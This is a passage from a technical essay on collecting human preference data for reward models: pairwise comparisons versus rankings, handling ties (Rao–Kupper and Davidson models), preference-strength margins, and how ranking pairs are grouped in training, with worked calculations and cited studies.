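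Pairs also let researchers choose which two sources to compare. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included pairs that compared a summary from the same baseline model with a human-written one. The labelers' preference between these two sources stayed roughly constant over the months, so it gave no sign that their standards were changing.

### Rating first, ranking second

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had labelers rank four to nine completions at a time "to speed up comparison collection". Labelers first saw each completion on its own beside the user's instruction. They rated its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. A final screen then showed all the completions together, and labelers sorted them into columns from best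 to worst (five in the published example). The researchers encouraged ties between completions of similar quality.

Labelers had read and rated every completion before they reached the ranking screen. The ratings alone could not determine the full order, because nine completions rated on a seven-point scale must include at least two with the same rating. Labelers had to order those completions or declare a tie. The reward model's loss used only the comparisons from the rankings.

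Reading the prompt only once accounts for less of the time saved here than in 2019. Half of the prompts in the reward model's training data were no more than 64 tokens long, while the answers that labelers wrote for customers' prompts averaged 88. At these lengths, a labeler who ranks four completions reads 416 tokens and produces six comparisons. Judging the same six pairs separately would mean reading 1,440 tokens. About two-thirds of the saving comes from reading each completion once instead of three times, and the rest from reading the prompt once instead of six times. The real saving was probably smaller, since people who sort several texts usually look back at them.

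Labelers also needed rules for comparing completions that were good in different ways. When labeling the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this order for the final evaluations because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They hadn't used that order in training because it would have required deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. The reward model was therefore trained on a somewhat different standard from the one labelers used to evaluate the finished policies.

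The evaluation instructions made an exception that let a much more helpful completion win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loans. If two completions were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, the labeler gave the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the user, or marked a tie if the task did not make this clear. In borderline cases, the labeler considered which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. In a separate test of toxic language, differences in toxicity took priority if every completion was a plausible continuation.

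### What one answer can convey

A query with $N$ possible answers conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits. A pair has two possible answers, so it conveys at most 1 bit. A ranking of $K$ completions without ties has $K!$ possible orders, so it conveys at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, and it implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons.

| Query | Possible answers | Most it can convey | Comparisons implied | Bits per completion shown |
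|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | 1 bit | 1 | 0.50 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 bits | 3 | 0.50 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 | 1.15 |
| Full ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 bits | 36 | 2.05 |

Choosing the best of four completions gives at most two bits and choosing between a pair gives at most one, so both give at most half a bit per completion shown. Measured in bits, the only advantage of the best of four is that the labeler reads the prompt once for four completions instead of once for two, which is the reason Ziegler and colleagues gave for using it. A ranking improves on both because the labeler also orders the losing completions after the same reading.

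The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine contain far less information than 36 separate judgments could. If $A$ is above $B$ and $B$ is above $C$, then $A$ must be above $C$, so recording that comparison adds nothing. The eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. The number of comparisons in a dataset can therefore overstate how much human judgment went into it. InstructGPT's reward model had 33,207 training prompts, so its rankings produced between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties. A million pairs judged separately would involve many more readings.

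Real answers also convey less information than the limits allow because some are predictable. If one summary is obviously gibberish, researchers learn nothing from the labeler's choice. An answer that a reward model can predict with 95% confidence conveys about 0.3 bits on average, even if the labeler never makes a mistake.

Disagreement lowers the figure again. In 2019, two labelers chose the same best summary of a Reddit post 46% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. In 2020, two labelers agreed on 72% of pairs, where random choice would give 50%. A rough calculation puts both on one scale. Suppose that every query has one truly best summary, that each labeler finds it with a fixed probability $p$, and that mistakes fall evenly on the $n-1$ other summaries. Two labelers then agree with probability

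$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{n-1}.$$

For the best of four, an agreement rate of 46% means $p$ is about 65%, and each answer conveys about 0.50 of its possible 2 bits. For pairs, an agreement rate of 72% means $p$ is about 83%, and each answer conveys about 0.35 of its possible 1 bit. The best of four still conveys more per query, but less per summary read (0.13 bits against 0.17).

The comparison was not controlled, because the labelers of 2020 had better training and supervision and judged summaries from different models. Some of the agreement in 2019 may also reflect a shared habit of choosing copied text, which conveys little about quality. Still, the calculation shows that the theoretical advantage of larger queries can shrink or disappear when people judge larger queries less consistently.

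### How long lists go wrong

A single mistake can affect more comparisons in a longer list. If a labeler misreads one summary in a pair, only one comparison is spoiled, but misreading one completion in a ranking of nine may spoil eight, because that completion is compared with each of the others. The resulting errors all overrate or all underrate the same completion, so they do not cancel out within the ranking.

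Longer lists are more tiring to read, which gives labelers a stronger reason to skim. If they do, agreement and the time spent on each completion should fall as lists get longer, and also towards the end of a shift. A shared shortcut, such as favoring summaries that copy sentences from the post, is harder to notice because it can raise agreement among labelers. Researchers can detect it by answering some queries themselves. In the 2019 experiments, labelers comparing Reddit summaries agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time. On cheerful continuations, where copying didn't help, they agreed slightly more with the researchers than with each other. The margins of error are up to five points, so these figures only suggest a shortcut. The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts, which supports this reading.

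There is little direct evidence on whether the people who ranked completions for InstructGPT got tired. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey about the work. About a third found it repetitive, slightly more did not, and most enjoyed it. The survey covered the job as a whole, so it can't show whether nine completions were harder to judge than four. The agreement rate for these labelers, 72.6%, is also not broken down by list length.

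**Order effects.** Survey researchers have long known that an option's place in a list affects how often people choose it. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin (1987) examined a survey that asked Americans to choose the most important qualities for a child from a list of thirteen. Some respondents saw the list in reverse order, and respondents chose a quality more often when it appeared near the start.

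The same bias is easy to detect in preference data if software shuffles the completions. Each of four positions should then win 25% of the time. If labelers choose the first completion without thinking in one query out of ten, the first position wins 32.5% of the time and each of the others 22.5%. Shuffling stops the bias from favouring any one model, but the careless answers still add noise to the data.

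**An arbitrary middle.** People can often spot the best and worst completions but may struggle to order those in between. Even careful labelers have this problem when most completions are of middling quality. If quality is normally distributed, the best of nine completions is on average 0.55 standard deviations ahead of the second best, while the fourth is only 0.27 ahead of the fifth. If one standard deviation equals two points of reward score, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a labeler will order two completions correctly 75% of the time when they are separated by the average gap at the top, and 63% of the time when they are separated by the average gap in the middle.

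In the data, two people's rankings of the same completions would agree on the best and worst and differ on those in the middle. Economists found a related problem in consumer surveys, where people may take less care when ranking the options they like less. *Specifying and Testing Econometric Models for Rank-Ordered Data* (Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud, 1987) addresses it by letting the amount of noise vary from one rank to the next. A reward model that gives all 36 comparisons equal weight does not account for this variation.

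Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, especially after training has narrowed what they write, and these are harder to judge. Ziegler and colleagues drew all the completions in a training query from a single policy, and they note that similar outputs played a large role as a result. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two varied samples from one trained policy, but about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a person's.

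In a best-of-four query, near-duplicates also distort the scores. The softmax formula assumes that the odds between two completions stay the same regardless of which others are shown. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this assumption in 1960 with the example of choosing among a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. Suppose people are evenly split between answers $A$ and $B$, and a researcher adds a near-copy of $B$. Those who preferred $B$ now divide evenly between its two versions, so $A$ wins 50% of the time and each version of $B$ wins 25%. Fitting the formula to these choices gives $A$ a score 0.69 higher than $B$, which implies that $A$ would beat $B$ in 67% of pairs, although the true figure is 50%. Researchers can check for this distortion by also showing some of the same completions in pairs.

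This affects a ranking less because a labeler who prefers $B$ will put both versions of it above $A$. But the order of those two versions is close to random unless the labeler can declare a tie.

### What later datasets chose

Pairs remained in use after 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used them for its assistant that year. Workers held open-ended conversations with a language model, which produced two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful and honest reply in conversations about ordinary tasks, and the more harmful one in a separate set where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. A ranking would fit awkwardly into this format because workers would have to read and order several long replies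 before every new message, and only one of those replies could continue the conversation.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes a family of models from Meta, gives a reason for using pairs. Annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses, usually from different versions of the model. The researchers preferred this format mainly because it let them collect the widest variety of prompts. They gathered more than a million comparisons this way, and they acknowledge that other formats are worth considering.

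*Llama 2* gives coverage of more requests as a reason for showing labelers pairs. A labeler who ranks nine answers to one request produces 36 comparisons, all about that request. A labeler who reads eight answers as four pairs produces only four comparisons, but they can cover four requests. A reward model for a general chatbot has to score answers to requests that no labeler has seen, so the wider coverage may improve the model more than the extra comparisons would. *Llama 2* does not test pairs against rankings with the same amount of human work.

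For Llama 3, Meta added an editing step to the pairwise comparison. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators compared two responses from different models and could then edit the better one. An edit produced a ranking of three responses: the edited one, the chosen one and the rejected one. The annotator reads only two texts from scratch, and the order of the top two is less doubtful because one is a deliberate improvement on the other. But editing takes time, and the annotator must be able to write a better answer as well as recognise one.

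Some projects still collected full rankings. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues asked volunteers to write both sides of conversations and rank different replies to the same message. Several volunteers could rank the same replies, and the researchers merged the rankings with a voting method that settles the clearest pairwise majorities first.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) mixed formats within a single conversation for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants from many countries wrote an opening message and rated up to four replies from different models on a sliding scale. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, which gave two replies per turn. The larger set of replies came at the start, where the aim was to compare models, and later turns required less reading.

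In 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA again chose pairs for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of more than 40,000 human-judged pairs that covers general questions, science, programming and several languages. They had at least three people judge each pair and mark how strongly they preferred one response. Stiennon and colleagues had made the opposite choice in 2020, usually collecting one judgment per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

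## Choosing the answers: ties, can't tell and degrees of confidence

A labeler who sees no clear winner between two items may think they are equally good, think one is slightly better, or be unable to judge. Suppose the items are two answers about the dose of a drug. If a pharmacist calls them equal, that is information about both answers, and the reward model should bring their scores together. If the pharmacist slightly prefers one, the scores should move a little apart. A labeler who can't check the dose has given no information about either answer, so the scores should stay as they are.

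Combining "tie" and "can't tell" into one answer distorts the learned scores. Suppose that people who can judge a pair prefer $A$ 80% of the time, but half the labelers can't judge it and press "tie". If training counts each tie as half a vote for each item, $A$'s share of the vote falls from 80% to 65%, and the learned score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

Christiano and colleagues offered "tie" and "can't tell" as separate answers. Later projects often removed the tie. Annotators for Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) had to choose one of two responses and say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or "negligibly better/ unsure", so the lowest grade covers both a faint preference and uncertainty. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset with three grades in each direction and no tie. Its annotators could also answer that neither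 response was valid, for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless, or skip a task they couldn't rate.

| Study | Answers a labeler could give | What training did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Either clip, "tie" or "can't tell" | Split a tie into two half votes and discarded "can't tell" |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A nine-point confidence scale | Used only which summary won |
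| Ouyang and colleagues | A ranking with ties | Dropped the tied pairs |
| *Llama 2* | Either response, in four grades | Set a margin for each grade |
| Wang and colleagues | Either response, in three grades, or "neither valid" | Discarded "neither valid" and tested three ways to use the grades |

### What a tie teaches

With a half-and-half target, the loss for a tied pair whose scores differ by $d$ is

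$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d).$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.693, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 0.916 at a score difference $d$ of 1.386 and to 1.549 at a difference of 3. Its slope is $\sigma(d)-\tfrac12$, so gradient descent moves the scores closer together, and the size of the slope is 0.30 at a difference of 1.386 and never more than 0.5. Because the loss on a tied pair can't fall below 0.693, a dataset with many ties will have a higher average loss even if the reward model fits it perfectly.

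A dropped tie adds nothing to the loss, so it can't correct the reward model's mistakes. For example, a labeler might call a short answer and a padded version of it tied, while the reward model scores the padded one 3 points higher. Training on the half-and-half target pushes the scores together with a gradient of 0.45. If researchers drop the pair, the reward model may keep scoring padded answers higher, and the policy will learn to pad. Ties between items that differ in length or layout are direct evidence that those features don't matter.

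Dropping a tie loses less information in a ranking, as in the work of Ouyang and colleagues, than in a separate pair, where it discards the whole query. If completions $B$ and $C$ tie below $A$ and above $D$, training still uses four comparisons that place both between $A$ and $D$. Those comparisons keep $B$ and $C$ in the same range but don't make their scores equal.

Each tie is also less informative when ties are common. Christiano and colleagues note that ties still gave their reward model significant information as long as they were not too frequent. A hundred ties between Atari clips in which nobody scores provide little more information than the first few.

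### Giving ties a probability of their own

The half-and-half target is a workaround, because the Bradley–Terry model still assigns no probability to a tie. Statisticians developed two extensions of the model decades ago, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind both.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the first in 1967. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if a person perceives the true difference $d = r_A - r_B$ plus a random error with a logistic distribution, and picks $A$ whenever the result is above zero. Rao and Kupper argued that some judges can't perceive small differences, so they added a threshold $\alpha$. The person picks $A$ if the perceived difference is above $\alpha$, picks $B$ if it is below $-\alpha$, and otherwise declares a tie:

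$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

The tie gets the remaining probability. Writing $\lambda = e^{r}$ for an item's strength and $\nu = e^{\alpha}$ for the tie parameter gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B)(\lambda_B+\nu\lambda_A)}.$$

At $\nu = 1$ the threshold is zero, so ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. At $\nu = 2$, two equal items each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If $A$ has four times the strength of $B$, still at $\nu = 2$, it wins with probability $4/(4+2) = 0.667$, loses with probability $1/(1+8) = 0.111$ and ties with probability 0.222. Bradley–Terry would give $A$ a 0.8 probability of winning and $B$ 0.2.

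Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from the ratio of wins to losses. In the Bradley–Terry model, an item with four times the strength wins four times as often as it loses. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule, since 0.667 is six times 0.111. Davidson kept the rule and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)}.$$

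The three outcomes then have the relative weights $\lambda_A$, $\lambda_B$ and $2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}$, and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}.$$

Setting $\nu = 0$ removes ties, and $\nu = 0.5$ makes equal items tie a third of the time. With $\nu = 0.5$ and strengths of 4 and 1, the weights are 4 for the stronger item winning, 1 for the weaker item winning and 2 for a tie.

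Researchers can safely drop ties under one of the two models but not the other. In the table below, the true score difference is always 1.386. The last two columns give the difference that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model would learn from unlimited answers.

| How people answer | $A$ wins | Tie | $B$ wins | Learned if ties are dropped | Learned if ties are split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.800 | none | 0.200 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
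| Rao–Kupper, $\nu = 2$ | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 1.792 | 1.253 |
| Davidson, $\nu = 0.5$ | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 1.386 | 0.916 |

If people answer as Davidson assumed, dropping ties leaves the score difference correct. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains why. Davidson's model works as if people first decided whether to declare a tie and, if not, chose a winner according to the Bradley–Terry formula. In the Rao–Kupper model, a single threshold determines both the ties and the winners, and dropping ties exaggerates the difference. Splitting ties shrinks it under either model. Researchers who keep the ties can fit both models and check which better predicts held-out answers. For InstructGPT, the direction of any bias from dropping ties therefore depends on how its labelers decided when to declare a tie.

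Public chatbot rankings also need a way to handle ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) presents the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models as alternatives to counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, as an earlier ranking did.

### Ties in language-model training

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the bias that arises when labelers have no tie option. They assumed that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and choose at random when they would rather declare a tie. On average, this has the same effect as splitting each tie. A true difference $\Delta$ then becomes a learned difference of

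$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so the learned difference is too small. With $\nu = 5$, a true difference of 0.5 becomes 0.28, and a true difference of 5 becomes 4.06. Small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones, so researchers can't correct both by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. That adjustment would work if every difference shrank by the same proportion.

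In a simulation with a known reward, modelling ties reduced the average error in the score difference by only 0.02 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the bias in Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, which has no ties. With a very small language model, test accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at $\nu = 5$. With a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected policy in 56% and 54% of the pairs for which they named a winner. The cause of these gains is unclear, because the algorithm as printed enlarges the current score difference before using it in the loss, which should make the learned difference even smaller.

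Their last experiment needed ties, but they had none labeled by humans, so they asked two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, whether the answers in each pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. The researchers then trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The version with a tie model won more often against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data rose, and it was clearly ahead when the data contained only ties.

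That last result is unsurprising, because ordinary DPO had to treat every tie as a win for one side. The chosen parameter also fits the tie counts badly. At $\nu = 5$, even two answers whose scores differ by 3 should tie 19% of the time, but the AI labelers found ties in about 0.5% and 2% of pairs. The labelers may have been much stricter about ties than people would be.

Chen and colleagues also applied tie models to DPO. In DPO, the score of a text is

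$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

apart from a constant for each prompt, so both tie formulas apply without further changes. The researchers set $\nu$ so that equal items tie half the time, which means 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson.

In one study, the ties were constructed automatically. A language model wrote 32 English translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure called BLEURT scored them. The best and worst translations became a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores became a tie. For Reddit summaries, an initial DPO model scored the existing human-labeled pairs, and the pair with the closest scores for each post became a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the pairs.

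Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scored item marked as the winner, made the policies worse. With either tie model, the policies performed about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the original language model. The main experiments did not include the simpler half-and-half target from 2017, so they don't show whether a full tie model works better than that target.

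The clearest effect was on the scores of tied translations that the policies had not seen. At one setting, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs gave these ties an average score difference near zero, but the standard deviation was 13.2, so it scored one of two nearly equal translations far above the other. Using the Rao–Kupper model and adding ties to the training data reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. This also raised the share of ties that the policy's scores identified correctly from 33% to 72%, but lowered the share of clear pairs identified correctly from 87% to 75%.

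*Reward Lightning* (2026) applies the Rao–Kupper approach to generated videos, training a reward model on wins, losses and ties with the tie parameter set to 5. It reports that training with the plain Bradley–Terry loss often produces sizeable score differences between tied videos, and that the tie loss concentrates those differences near zero. Like the two studies from 2024, it fixes the tie parameter in advance. When the ties come from human labelers, researchers could instead estimate the parameter from the data, and even give each labeler a separate value, since some people declare ties more readily than others.

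### The case for forcing a choice

Tired labelers can use a tie button to avoid difficult comparisons. Wang and colleagues left it out to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look more closely at small differences, though they present this as a motivation, not a result. Forcing a choice is worthwhile if people have a faint preference that they would otherwise record as a tie. If they have no preference, they answer at random, which averages out to half a vote for each option but adds noise.

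The dataset offers some evidence of faint preferences. Annotators also rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and when two responses had the same rating, the combined answers favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. But chance could produce much of this. Wang and colleagues collected three to five answers per pair, kept the three most similar and rounded their average. If three annotators chose at random between the two mildest answers, they would all agree, and so favour one response, a quarter of the time. With five such annotators, at least three would always agree, so the combined answer would always favour one response.

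*Llama 2* provides a better test because it reports how often reward models correctly predicted the choices in each grade. The figures below are for the helpfulness model on helpfulness data and the safety model on safety data.

| Grade | Helpfulness: choices predicted correctly | Safety: choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
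| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Forced choices in the lowest grade were only slightly more predictable than coin flips, so the reward models of 2023 could learn little from them. The choices weren't necessarily close to random, because a better reward model might predict them more accurately.

Removing the button also doesn't remove ties from the data. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of pairs in the NVIDIA dataset whose average preference rounded to zero. If two people mildly prefer one response and a third mildly prefers the other, the average is a third of a grade, which rounds to zero, so the pair is excluded despite the majority. A target of half and half, or of two thirds and one third, would have kept these pairs in training.

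### Using the strength of a preference

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers for a confidence level with every comparison, but their training loss used only which summary won. They used the confidence levels to choose among reward models, which they tested only on choices above a confidence threshold. They set each labeler's threshold at the level above which the labeler's choices agreed with the researchers' 80% of the time. Less confident answers were less useful for training than confident ones, but leaving them out still made the reward model less accurate. Even a label that is right 60% of the time carries some information, and its errors partly cancel over many pairs.

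*Llama 2* puts the grade into the loss as a margin:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m),$$

where $m$ is larger for "significantly better" than for "slightly better". Without a margin, the model gives the right answer even odds when the scores are equal. With a margin of 3, it reaches even odds only when the winner scores 3 points higher, so training keeps pushing the scores apart for longer. Meta found that margins improved the accuracy of its helpfulness model, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

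Wang and colleagues compared this loss with the ordinary one and with a third version, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade:

$$L = -m\log\sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

A "much better" answer, with $m = 3$, then has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" one. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the scores apart when the winner already leads by 1.386.

| Grade | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
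|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (1) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Better (2) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Much better (3) | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The two methods behave differently when the grades carry no information. If everyone marks every choice "slightly better" and 80% prefer $A$, the scaled loss settles at the usual difference of 1.386. The margin loss settles at 2.15, because it requires an extra gap in favor of whichever answer was chosen, and $A$ was chosen more often. The margin loss uses the Rao–Kupper formula for a win without the formula for a tie, as Chen and colleagues point out for a related version of DPO. The scores spread out because there are no tied pairs to pull them back together, as there are in the full Rao–Kupper model.

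The test used 6,766 training pairs and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained some reward models starting from the original language model and others starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. They evaluated the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the better answer is known. They also trained policies with a DPO version of each loss and evaluated them on Arena-Hard.

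| Loss | Reward model, from the plain language model | Reward model, from the rating model | Policy on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

Scaling the loss gave the best reward model from both starting points. Adding a margin made no difference from the first. From the second, a rating model, it added 0.3 points but only matched that model's own score of 93.0. With about 3,000 test pairs, chance alone can move each score by half a point or more, so the advantage of scaling is plausible but small. The advantage did not carry over to the policies, whose Arena-Hard scores differed by much less than their margins of error of nearly three points.

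Meta dropped the margin a year after introducing it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. With enough pairs, how often people choose one kind of answer over another already shows how large the difference is, so the grade adds less. Meta still used the grades to select data. It filtered out pairs of similar responses before training the reward model, and it used only pairs in which annotators had marked one response as better or significantly better for DPO training.

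This seems to contradict Stiennon and colleagues' finding that filtering hurts. But Meta had collected 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2*, about eight times as many as the paper counts in OpenAI's summary dataset, so losing some would hurt Meta less. Filtering may also help DPO more than it helps a separate reward model, since Chen and colleagues found that near-ties marked as wins made DPO policies worse.

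### When a grade records a habit

Using a margin assumes that "much better" means the same thing to every labeler. Suppose one labeler marks nearly every choice "much better" and another marks nearly every choice "slightly better", although the pairs they judge are equally far apart in quality. With margins of 3 and 1, the reward model learns larger differences from the first labeler's pairs. If the first labeler mostly judged answers about cooking and the second mostly judged answers about law, the model will score cooking answers further apart than law answers that differ just as much in quality. The scaled loss has a milder form of this problem, since it gives each of the first labeler's choices three times the weight of each of the second's.

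Averaging several people's grades reduces this effect. In the NVIDIA test, three people graded each pair, and Wang and colleagues removed the pairs with the widest disagreement, so one person's habits had limited influence. Most projects collect one answer per pair, so that person's habits directly affect the margin. The test therefore shows what grades can add under favourable conditions.

Researchers can check whether a person's grades are informative if several people judge some of the same pairs. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, which would be enough for this check. If other labelers agree with someone's "much better" choices more often than with their "slightly better" ones, the grades add information to the choices. If they agree equally often with both, the grades reflect only how that person uses the scale, and a margin based on them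 adds noise. *Llama 2* reports higher agreement when the responses in a pair were more distinct, so its grades were informative across the whole group, but individual annotators may still have used them differently.

The same check could replace hand-chosen margins. If other labelers agree with a labeler's "slightly better" choices 60% of the time and their "much better" choices 90% of the time, training can use 0.6 and 0.9 as the targets for those pairs. The score differences then converge to 0.41 and 2.20. A tie is treated as another grade, with a target of 0.5. Two labelers who use the grades differently get the same target wherever their choices are equally reliable.

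*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the scale and asking which of two preferences is stronger, that is, whether $A$ is further ahead of $B$ than $C$ is of $D$. The current score difference of the weaker pair then serves as the margin for the stronger pair. Training treats this margin as a fixed number, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

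In an experiment with a small Llama model, one version of the method predicted preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest alternative, and also beat a version of DPO that used the true margins. It got more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones. Another version, which drew the pairs of preferences at random, was less accurate on the test set but tracked the strength of preferences better.

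The labels came from differences between language models' scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether people answer such questions more consistently than they use a scale. A person would also have to read four responses, often to two different prompts, to give one answer about strength. For long completions, that could take about as long as judging two ordinary pairs.

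## Training on rankings: extracted pairs and whole-list models

The losses described so far take one judgment at a time, but a labeler who ranks nine completions produces a single ordered list. Researchers can break the list into pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair, or they can fit a model that gives the whole list a probability. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings to speed up labeling and trained on the pairs extracted from them. Its researchers found that the way they grouped these pairs determined whether the reward model was good or poor.

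### From a ranking to a loss

The procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* has five steps for each prompt:

1. List all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs in the ranking of $K$ completions.
2. Remove the pairs that the labeler marked as tied.
3. Run the reward model once on each completion, together with the prompt, to get $K$ scores.
4. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss for every remaining pair from those scores, and average the losses.
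5. Use the average as one element of a training batch, so that all the pairs from a prompt change the network in the same update.

For one prompt, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

where the sum runs over the pairs and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the higher-ranked and lower-ranked completion. Read literally, the divisor still counts tied pairs. A ranking of four with one tie then has five losses divided by six, so prompts with many ties have slightly less influence.

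The 33,207 training prompts produced between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, counting ties. Each batch held 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 pairs, so one pass over the data took about 519 updates.

Scoring each completion once also saves a lot of computation. A ranking of nine completions gives 36 pairs, and a program that handles each pair separately runs the network twice per pair, or 72 times. Storing the scores reduces this to nine runs, plus 36 subtractions that take almost no computation.

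### Why shuffled pairs overfitted

A simpler approach is to shuffle all the pairs into one dataset, as if each had come from a separate query. When OpenAI's researchers did this, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, matching the training pairs too closely and predicting new ones badly.

In a ranking of nine, each completion appears in eight pairs, and the prompt appears in all 36. Shuffled pairs usually land in different batches, so one pass over them is closer to eight passes over the completions. Even with each ranking's pairs kept in one batch, a second pass over the data quickly raised the reward model's validation loss (the loss on data kept out of training), although changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. The researchers trained their imitation models for 16 passes, and human ratings of those models kept improving even after their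 validation loss had begun to rise.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* attributes the overfitting to repetition but doesn't explain how repetition causes it. Memorisation could be the reason. The best of nine answers wins all eight of its pairs, so after a few updates the network can predict the remaining results by recognising the text as a winner, without learning what made it good. The training loss falls, but what the network has memorised doesn't help with new prompts.

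When the pairs are grouped, the network learns from each completion once per pass. Within that update, a completion's wins and losses partly cancel. Suppose four completions $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the labeler ranks them in that order. Losing to $A$ pushes $B$'s score down by 0.27, while beating $C$ and $D$ pushes it up by 0.27 and 0.12. The net push is 0.12 upwards, or 0.02 after dividing by the six pairs.

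The pairs are as closely related as before, and one misplaced completion still affects many of them. The grouped version nevertheless achieved "much improved" validation accuracy and loss, though the paper gives no figures for the improvement. Besides the repetition, grouping changed the number of updates and the relative weight of each ranking. If each batch had held 64 shuffled pairs, one pass would have taken between about 3,100 and 18,700 updates instead of 519. Shuffling also gives a ranking of nine completions six times as many training examples as a ranking of four, while averaging gives the two rankings equal weight. Repetition is the most likely cause of the difference in results, but the paper doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

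### The probability of a whole ranking

The Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining item, avoids pairs altogether. It combines a rule about choice that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 with a model of rankings that Robin Plackett published in 1975. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, add that the choices are independent of each other. Each one follows the softmax formula from the best-of-four queries, so a ranking has the probability

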